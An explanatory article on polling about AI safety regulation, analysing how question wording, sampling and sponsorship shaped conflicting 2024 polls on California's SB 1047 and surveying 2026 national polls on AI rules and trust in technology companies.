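# Public opinion polls on AI safety regulation and the technology industry's influence over it

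## SB 1047 and how polls on policy are made

Polls on AI safety regulation measure public opinion on whether governments should set safety rules for companies that build AI, what those rules should require, and whether the companies deserve trust without them. American pollsters have asked about these issues regularly since 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Research centres and news organisations run some of the polls, while campaign groups and technology interests pay for others, usually hoping to show legislators what voters want.

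Much of the argument over how far to trust polls on AI regulation goes back to SB 1047, a California bill. Polls in 2024 put support for it among Californians anywhere from 28% to 77%, and parties to the debate had paid for several of those polls. Understanding why the results varied so much takes some knowledge of both the bill and polling.

### What the bill would have done

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have applied to very few companies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, or if a developer spent more than $10 million on further training of such a model. The harms it aimed to prevent included chemical,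 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage, and crimes of that size by a model acting with little human supervision.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, write a safety plan, and publish a redacted copy of the plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause one of these harms, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The state attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing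 power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they worked with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, to promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis from June, names these sponsors and lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade association TechNet among the opponents. Some of the industry's richest firms also opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that it would hinder innovation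 and investment. Meta and Google also sent letters, and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed one with more than 130 founders, as The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill too, arguing in part that national security risks are a federal matter. Its competitor Anthropic gave what Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, calls measured support after some of Anthropic's proposed amendments were adopted.

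The log in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024, so the accuracy of a poll question about the bill could depend on when it was asked. The Y Combinator letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, which Wiener disputed. The claim grew out of a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing. The legislature later removed the criminal penalty for perjury, so a poll question that mentioned jail would have been arguable in July but wrong by September.

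The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Bloomberg Law's same-day report, *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024), gave lower counts of 41 to 7 and 29 to 9, but the legislative log is the better authority. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act, but objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a successor by the same senator that requires major developers to meet safety standards and disclose risks, as SiliconANGLE reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025).

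### Whom a poll reaches

A pollster first has to decide whose opinion to measure. The widest group is all adults, which includes people who cannot vote. Registered voters are a narrower group, and likely voters are narrower still. Likely voters are also harder to define, because the pollster has to guess who will turn out, usually from past voting and stated intentions. A sample of adults suits a question about what the public wants, but campaigns and legislators tend to care more about likely voters. Two honest polls on the same bill can differ somewhat just because they sampled different groups.

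The pollster then needs respondents, who may come from a probability panel, a standing group recruited by random selection. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, explains that Pew staff draw home addresses at random from a list of nearly every address in the country, write to them by post, and let people answer by web or phone. People cannot volunteer to join. Because this method is slow and expensive, many polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up online, often for small rewards.

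The weakness of opt-in panels is that some respondents answer in bad faith and some are bots. Kennedy calculates that someone running five AI bot accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could hypothetically make $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 for cheating on Pew's panel, where members take fewer than two surveys a month. Bogus respondents who rush through surveys for the money tend to give positive answers, such as "yes" or "approve".

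Bogus respondents distort some results more than others. Suppose 5% of a sample is bogus and always says yes. If real support for a policy is 50%, the poll reports 52.5%, a minor error. If only 2% of people hold an unusual belief, the poll reports 6.9%, more than three times the real figure. Pew has an interest in criticizing opt-in polls because it promotes the more expensive probability method, but Kennedy concedes that the two may give similar results when the aim is to measure the opinion of all adults on a topic. She is much more critical of opt-in figures for young adults. An opt-in poll's overall result on an AI bill therefore deserves more trust than its breakdown by age.

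No sample will match the population, whatever its source, so pollsters correct for the differences by weighting the answers. If college graduates make up 60% of respondents but 40% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as two thirds of an answer and everyone else's as one and a half. Polls do this for several characteristics at once, such as age, sex, race and education. Weighting can only correct differences that the pollster knows about and adjusts for. Poor weighting can also make a poll with a good sample inaccurate, and Kennedy notes that some probability polls in recent elections missed badly for this reason.

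### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. By convention, pollsters use 1.96 so that about 95 in 100 repeated surveys would give a result within that margin of the truth. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters normally quote it for that case. With 1,018 respondents, it is ±3.1 percentage points.

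Weighting increases the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count for more than others carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. The adjustment for graduates above, by itself, raises the variance (the square of the typical chance error) by a factor of about 1.17. With several adjustments, a factor of 1.3 is common. The margin grows with the square root of that factor, so ±3.1 becomes ±3.5, the same as in an unweighted poll of 783 people.

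Margins of error are larger for subgroups. A quarter of that sample, 254 people, has a margin of about ±7 points after the same correction, so a reported five-point shift on a bill among young voters or Republicans is often just sampling error. The formula also assumes random selection, but members of opt-in panels volunteer. Pollsters who quote a margin for such a panel are assuming that weighting has made it comparable to a random sample.

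Two independent polls with margins of error of ±3.5 points can easily differ by 2 or 3 points by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than about 5 points and cannot explain one of 49. The margin of error covers only sampling error, so a badly worded question put to a million people would still have a tiny margin.

### Why wording matters so much here

The wording of a poll question has only a small effect on people who have followed the issue for years, because they already have an opinion. People who have never heard of a bill can judge it only by the poll's description. Most people will not have read a technical bill like SB 1047, with its computing threshold and ten sets of amendments, so their answers depend heavily on how the poll describes it.

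Pollsters can ask whether people have heard of the bill and what they think of it, and accept that many will have no view. More often they use a briefing question, which describes the policy, sometimes with arguments for and against, and then asks whether people support or oppose it. This can be reasonable, because legislators may want to know how voters would react once a debate reached them, and answers of "never heard of it" don't help much with that. But the result measures opinion among people who have just heard those arguments. Outside the poll, voters hear some arguments more than others, from sources they trust or distrust, and most hear none at all.

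The writer of a briefing question also has to choose which facts to include. The writer could truthfully say that SB 1047 required safety tests to prevent mass casualties and applied only to models costing over $100 million, or that it let the state sue AI developers and that Google and Meta thought it would drive innovation away. I expect these descriptions would produce different poll results. A writer who includes both still has to decide how strong to make each side's case, and whether to report a prediction that the other side thinks is false.

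A leading question pushes respondents towards one answer. These two invented questions could describe the same bill: "Should California protect its residents from catastrophic AI attacks?" and "Should California put new bureaucratic controls on its leading industry?" Loaded words like these are easier to spot than other ways of leading, such as giving arguments for only one side, or giving one side a specific danger and the other a vague worry. Readers therefore need the topline, which gives each question's exact wording and overall results, to judge a poll. A press release with a percentage and a paraphrase is not enough.

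Trade-off questions make respondents choose between two goods, such as safety rules and speed of development. They can reveal more than a plain question, because almost anyone will favour safety when it appears to require no sacrifice. But respondents have to accept the premise that the two goods conflict, and this was disputed in the case of SB 1047. Its corporate opponents predicted that it would hamper innovation, while the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that its requirements were "not onerous". A pollster who asks people to choose between the bill and innovation therefore adopts the opponents' view.

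Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, particularly when they have no firm view, so asking "Do you agree that the state should regulate AI?" will usually overstate support for regulation slightly. Asking "Do you support or oppose" reduces the problem by presenting both answers equally. Pollsters can also read the statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half.

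The other effect comes from offering "not sure" as an answer. Imagine 100 people, of whom 40 support a bill, 20 oppose it and 40 have no opinion. With "not sure" as an option, measured support is 40%. Without it, some of the undecided will pick a side. If all of them do, support rises to 60% if they split evenly and 70% if three quarters say yes, even though nobody has changed their mind. For an obscure bill, this may be the largest single difference between two polls. Readers can check for it by seeing whether the reported support and opposition add up to less than 100%.

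The best way to measure any of these effects is to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question. Because the halves otherwise differ only by chance, a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. With 1,018 respondents and the same weighting as before, a gap of more than about 7 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Comparing two separate polls gives much weaker evidence, because their samples, dates and question order may also differ.

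### What counts as a push poll

Critics often call a slanted survey a push poll, but pollsters reserve the term for a worse practice, in which the caller has little use for the answers. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), push polls are political telemarketing disguised as research, meant to persuade large numbers of voters, and are not surveys.

AAPOR lists the usual signs of a push poll. The caller asks one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue, and describes it in uniformly negative or positive terms. The organisation behind the calls gives no name or a false one. It may make many thousands of calls, without random sampling. AAPC, the trade association of American political consultants, adds that such calls typically last 30 to 60 seconds.

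Campaigns also run message tests, which AAPOR accepts as legitimate. These are real surveys that test arguments, including harsh ones, to see which work. They normally interview a random sample of 400 to 1,500 people, ask more than a few questions, mention both sides of an issue or more than one candidate, and collect details such as age and education. Pollsters may withhold the client's name during the interview because knowing it could bias the answers. AAPC distinguishes real pollsters by their purpose: they give respondents new information to simulate a campaign debate and see how they respond, not to change their votes.

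By this standard, a survey of a thousand Californians about an AI bill is very unlikely to be a push poll, however slanted its questions, because a thousand people are too few to be worth persuading in a state that size. If the survey persuades anyone, it will be the legislators and journalists who read the headline result. The questions can still be unfair, and AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standards as any other poll. It asks whether they include false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents with fairness and respect. A commissioned poll can have a proper sample, a normal length and a named polling firm and still include false or misleading statements.

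## Polls on SB 1047 and the dispute over their wording

Seven polls in 2024 asked broad samples of voters about SB 1047, and only one found more opposition than support. Supporters of the bill paid for most of them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, another supporter, commissioned a national YouGov poll, the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran three polls of Californians that summer. It published the July results in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and the early-August results in its *Poll*, and The American Prospect reported the late-August result.

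The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision to conduct a poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), written by one of the firm's partners, presents the results. AIPI wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and released it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

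| Dates (2024) | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Gist of the wording | Support–oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 | Safety tests to prevent catastrophic harm; no opposing arguments | 77% support |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59–20 |
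| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | The bill "as currently written"; release omits the exact question | 65–25 |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce; Bold Decision | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.1 | New agency, fines on small startups, companies leaving; no supporting arguments | 28–46 |
| Late August | AIPI | Californians, ±4.2 | Same opening sentence as in July | 70% support |
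| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action; YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | Almost the same as in May | 78–12 (80–20 for signing) |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | New requirements and state board; arguments from both sides | 62–25 |

A Latino Community Foundation poll found 75% support for SB 1047 among California's Latino voters, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

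### What the questions contained

AIPI found 65% support for SB 1047 on 4 and 5 August. Four days later, the Chamber's pollster began a survey that found 28% support. Both firms interviewed California voters online, and public opinion on a state bill doesn't fall by 37 points in a week, so most of the gap must come from differences in their questions.

The questions that drew the most support included no arguments against the bill. Binder's question described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", for example by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, its developer would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the state attorney general. YouGov used almost the same wording. The description is a fair account of the bill's central idea, but it leaves out the costs, audits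 and new state body, and few people will oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons.

YouGov then asked whether Governor Newsom should sign the bill, without offering "not sure" as an answer, and 80% said he should. Economic Security Project Action put that figure in its headline. Support was 2 points higher than in the previous question and opposition was 8 points higher, so most of the people who had been unsure probably chose "reject it" once "not sure" was removed.

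AIPI's July question described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It then gave supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' arguments that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most.

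The Chamber's question did not mention safety, testing or any harm from AI. Respondents read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people expected "burdensome regulations" like this to drive companies, investment and jobs away. None of the other main questions with published wording mentioned fines of that size or state bureaucrats.

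No version mentioned the $100 million threshold. The Binder and YouGov polls came close with "most powerful AI systems", and the joint poll referred to "large AI models", but respondents could not have learned from any of the questions how few companies the bill covered.

### The Chamber's question and its defence

The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes in late August, but did not publish the full results at first. Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing for The American Prospect, obtained the question's wording and asked both sides about it. Senator Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". It was not strictly a push poll, because Bold Decision ran a real survey under its own name. Wiener's other complaint, that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", is more serious.

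Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, said the wording came directly from the bill and pointed to its text on financial penalties. She was right that the fines could reach tens of millions of dollars, at least for repeat violations. But the spending threshold that makes those fines so large also excludes small startups. Lovely wrote that the threshold, $100 million, exceeded the estimated training cost of any known model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the claim that the bill directly applied to startups and small businesses potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of it.

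The phrase "new California state regulatory agency" is easier to defend. When Bold Decision interviewed voters, the bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance. Amendments on 15 August replaced it with a smaller board, so this part of the question was accurate at the time but out of date when the Chamber publicised the result. Still, as Brookings points out, developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans, so it is a stretch to say the agency would determine how they could build models. The fines were for breaking duties set out in the bill itself, and the attorney general would have had to sue to collect them.

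The poll question attributed to "some" the view that companies would leave California, and opponents of the bill did predict this. But the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in the state, so companies could not have escaped it just by moving their headquarters elsewhere.

The order of the questions also mattered. Just before asking about SB 1047, Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty percent called this very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that the bill might drive the industry out. Rosenblatt later reported that voters "express great concern" about the effect of laws like SB 1047 on innovation, jobs and the economy. None of the five questions in his memo was about that concern, which the pollster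 had introduced.

A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that the question was "really badly biased" and that it was surprising that only 46% were opposed. Supporters of the bill made a similar point. The 46% figure is not evidence of hidden support, however, since 26% chose "neutral" and only 28% were in favour. The Chamber's poll is decent evidence that Californians would dislike a law that fined small startups for disobeying officials, but it is very weak evidence of their views on SB 1047.

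### Criticism of AIPI's questions

Opponents also dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or commissioned them, according to Lovely's article for The Guardian after the veto. These ties are a reason to read the questions closely, and those in AIPI's July topline do lend the criticism some support.

AIPI's description made the bill sound like a rule for punishing careless companies after a disaster. It left out the audits and the new agency, the Frontier Model Division. When AIPI asked about the agency later in the survey, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it, while 74% supported safety measures in general. Someone who disliked new agencies could have backed the bill in the main question without knowing that it would create one.

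The arguments were also uneven. Supporters warned of specific dangers, whereas opponents argued in part that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have sounded more like an insult than a reason. But the wording favoured the opponents in other ways. Their arguments were longer, came last, and included the claim about small developers without the spending threshold that would have answered it. The strategist who criticised the Chamber's poll called AIPI's late-August version "a much fairer question", which seems right.

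AIPI was less careful in presenting the results. Its press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, calls 59% an "overwhelming majority". It describes support as even higher among Democrats (71%) and independents (51%), although 51% is lower than 59%. It omits the Republican result on the bill (44% in favour, 33% against). It also reports 73% support for making companies test large models for catastrophic capabilities, but AIPI's topline figure is 67%.

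The release emphasized that 64% of tech workers supported the bill. Wiener's office drew on this finding in a press release on the California State Senate website, claiming that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. AIPI's July breakdown shows 58% support among everyone else, 6 points lower. If one respondent in ten worked in tech, the margin of error for that group alone would be about ±16 points, too large for the poll to establish a difference in either direction.

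The July answers also suggest support was fairly soft. While 59% supported the bill, 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and only 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for it. The share who were unsure rose from 22% on the main question to 38% on the one about legislators. When asked about a legislator's support for the bill, 47% said it would make no difference to how they themselves voted.

In early August, AIPI polled voters on the changes Anthropic was seeking to the bill. It found that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only afterwards. Voters also preferred to keep the Frontier Model Division, by 56% to 16%, and 51% thought companies should not be able to redact their published safety plans. The legislature later removed the division, allowed redactions, and narrowed the attorney general's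 power to sue before harm occurred. The 65% who backed the bill that week were therefore judging a stricter version than the one Newsom vetoed.

### Whether support rose over the summer

AIPI's three polls found 59% support for SB 1047 in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August. The 11-point rise from July to late August is too large to attribute to chance, but the 6-point rise from July to early August could have been chance. The margin of error for the change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. This is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points, for July and early August, and about 6.7 points for July and late August.

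That comparison holds only if AIPI asked the same question both times. The wording was probably the same or close to it. The opening sentence that The American Prospect printed from the late-August poll matches July's exactly, and the strategist's comments imply that arguments from both sides followed.

Even so, the bill may not have gained net support. Opposition rose from 20% to 25% between July and early August, so the supporters' lead barely changed, from 39 points to 40. The share with no opinion fell by about half. Support for individual provisions also rose, from 74% to 83% for safety measures, from 73% to 82% for emergency shutdown, and from 70% to 80% for liability. Publicity about the bill could have helped undecided people make up their minds, but such similar increases across provisions could also come from a sample of people more willing to give an opinion. These polls do not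 show which explanation is correct.

Lovely wrote in The Guardian that majorities for the bill "rose over time", which is true within AIPI's own series. But across all the statewide polls that found majorities, support went from 77% in May to 59%, 65%, 70% and then 62% in September, and much of that movement comes from changes in the questions.

### The joint poll

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, presents the September poll as their answer to the Chamber. AIPI explains that the poll followed criticism of earlier research showing widespread support. Either way, the poll was well designed, because Ball, who opposed the bill, developed the questions with AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, and helped word the case against the bill.

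The main question used less emotive language than its predecessors, dropping the terms "catastrophic" and "fear mongering". It described new requirements for developers of large models, including safety protocols, audits and certification, along with a new state board and civil actions by the attorney general. Opponents were now described as arguing that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and safety research. Supporters again cited cyberattacks and biological weapons, but their argument now came last. Respondents favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%).

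Support was lower in the questions that followed. AIPI and Ball gave respondents a fuller set of arguments, including the opponents' view that AI laws should deal with current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. After hearing these arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. AIPI and Ball then told respondents who was on each side. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many startups and investors. With this information, 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, while 19% were unsure.

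The lead therefore shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the fall. But the questions differed, since agreeing more with one camp is not quite the same as supporting a bill, and the question with the names added arguments about innovation, vague language and the burden on startups.

The party breakdown suggests that the names themselves had some effect. Democratic agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% once respondents learned that Pelosi and Breed, both Democrats, opposed the bill. Republican agreement went from 46% to 47%, perhaps because Musk supported it. A real campaign would have included many such cues, so 48% may be a better guide than 62% to where opinion would have ended up. AIPI's headline that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it uses the 62% figure,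 while the ratio on the last version of the question was about 1.5.

Ball's case against the bill was partly legal. In October he appeared with Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues on a Lawfare podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), and argued that nobody knew what "reasonable care" would mean for fast-changing models, or when a model had "materially enabled" a harm. He also doubted that the bill was compatible with open-source versions of much more capable systems. The survey's main question included the open-source objection, but the legal one appeared only later, as a complaint about "vague language". A short survey probably could not explain the legal objection adequately.

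### State or federal rules

The results of the Chamber's poll and the joint poll also seem to conflict on who should regulate AI. Bold Decision asked where policies for safe and responsible AI were "best addressed", and 51% said at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws.

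These answers are compatible, because someone can think a national law would be best and still want California to act while there isn't one. If the two samples were comparable, at least 17% of voters preferred federal rules without wanting to rule out state ones. According to Rosenblatt's heading, Californians wanted AI policy set by the federal government and "not California", but his question doesn't support a claim that strong, particularly as respondents had just read his description of SB 1047. The joint poll's figures apply only to a situation in which Congress does nothing.

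## National surveys on AI rules and trust in technology companies

Most national surveys ask whether the government should regulate AI more, and few ask about a particular bill. The general question avoids disputes over how to describe a law, but it leaves respondents to imagine the rules. In independent surveys from 2026, between 65% and 79% of Americans wanted more regulation or said the government was doing too little, including majorities in both parties. Results on trust in technology companies vary much more.

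### Whether the government does enough

In October 2026, Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 Americans, and 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

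The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center has asked a probability panel twice whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount about AI. In June and July 2026, 68% of 1,320 adults said too little, 22% about right and 8% too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February and March, 65% had said too little. Most respondents took part both times, so the center could also check whether individuals had changed their answers. The change was not statistically significant in either comparison.

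USC's figure is 8 points above Annenberg's summer result, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. USC asked later, after news coverage of warnings about rogue AI agents, and its survey also covered data centres and distrust of the companies behind them. Either the timing or the other topics could have raised USC's result.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% favoured more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% favoured less. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises on political messaging, but its results by party (74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans) are close to Annenberg's.

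For *Industry Regulation* (2026), YouGov asked 1,116 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 17 and 20 March whether various industries should be more or less regulated. Each person rated 25 of 45 industries, so only 683 rated AI, giving a margin of error of about ±5 points. Fifty-nine percent wanted AI "much more" regulated and another 20% "somewhat more". Cryptocurrency had the next highest "much more" share, at 44%. The combined share wanting more regulation was 79% for AI, 51% for food and beverages, and 31% for restaurants, so a general liking for regulation explains only part of the support for regulating AI. Democrats and Republicans were also unusually close on AI, with 69% and 57% wanting it much more regulated, compared with 66% and 19% for firearms.

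Pew's figures are older and lower. In 2024, 58% of the people it surveyed worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Pew was asking about future regulation, but RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* presents the figures as a judgment of what the government had already done.

### Safety rules against speed

In a 2025 survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Republicans chose the rules nearly as often as Democrats (79% to 88%). Most respondents (79%) also said it was important for the United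 States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

The question has some weaknesses as evidence about safety regulation. It combines safety with data security, so someone mainly concerned about companies leaking personal records would have given the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons. Its reference to "maintaining" rules also implies that a body of AI safety rules already existed. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll did not explore which rules people wanted to keep. Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for a follow-up in June 2026. Its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), reports that trust in AI was still low and had barely changed, but gives no new result for the trade-off.

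A poll from the following September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), removes the doubt about data security. It found that 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement, even though the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed.

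These are large majorities, but the questions made it easy to favor delay because they left out how much slower development would be and what respondents themselves might have to give up.

Gallup also found that 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the government to write the rules for private companies. Almost as many, 53%, wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and 16% would have let each company write its own. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen more than one option.

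In three polls, most Americans said AI was developing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 members of a probability panel from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, put the share at 63%. An Economist/YouGov poll put it at 71%, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

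AP-NORC and Pew found similar shares saying AI is moving too fast, even though Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose. In Pew's survey, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, compared with 27% and 8% in AP-NORC's. People who answered "too fast" therefore seem to already hold that view, rather than being undecided and pushed by the question into choosing. But someone can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that a law would help.

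### Confidence in government, and how the parties switched places

Many people who want AI regulated doubt that the government will do it effectively. In its February survey, Pew Research Center found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

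Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government on AI, a change the totals don't show. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. By 2026, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. The most likely explanation is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, because partisans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency.

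Other polls fit this explanation. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May whether government policy would make sure that AI is used appropriately. Sixty-seven percent said it probably or certainly would not, including 80% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans. In a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a figure that had hardly changed since 2023. The total would stay steady if Democrats had lost about as much confidence as Republicans had gained.

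A change of president explains less about trust in companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. Voters may have come to associate the industry with the administration, but Pew's figures aren't enough to confirm that. Republican distrust may also have stopped falling. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, though they were still the most trusting political group.

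Distrust of government makes the demand for regulation harder to interpret. Annenberg found in February and March that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little, and Pew found in February that 67% doubted it could regulate well. If both figures are right, at least 32% of adults held both views, because the figures add up to 132%. Among Democrats, the same calculation gives at least 51%.

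Some of these people may think regulators are incompetent, in which case new rules would disappoint them. Others may lack confidence because they see the government refusing to regulate. In *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, a teacher in Utah complained that federal policy amounted to letting companies do whatever they wanted. Both groups would give the same answer to Pew's question.

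In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the companies themselves. Navigator Research also found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. But people can distrust AI companies without wanting Congress to control them. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee the technology, 28% said the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

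### How much people distrust the companies

Five surveys from 2026 show that the measured level of distrust depends on the question asked. They are the Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and USC surveys and YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which polled 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March.

| Survey (2026) | Whom respondents judged, and on what | Answers counted as distrust | Share |
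|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February–March | Technology companies, on using technology responsibly | "Not much" or "not at all" | 46% |
| Pew Research Center, February | U.S. companies, on developing and using AI responsibly | "Not too much" or no confidence | 59% |
| Gallup | Businesses, on using AI responsibly | Anything below "some" | About 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Leaders of AI companies, in general | "Not so much" or none | 74% |
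| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Big tech companies, on serving society's interest in developing data centres | "Not at all" only | 71% |

YouGov's respondents split almost evenly, with 47% trusting technology companies and 46% distrusting them. Pew found distrust 13 points higher during the same weeks, so changes in the news can't explain the difference. YouGov's question did not mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of companies that make other products, such as laptops. Earlier in the questionnaire, 76% had said computers were good for society, while only 29% said so of AI. Respondents also rated politicians and foreign governments in the same list, and technology companies may have looked fairly responsible by comparison.

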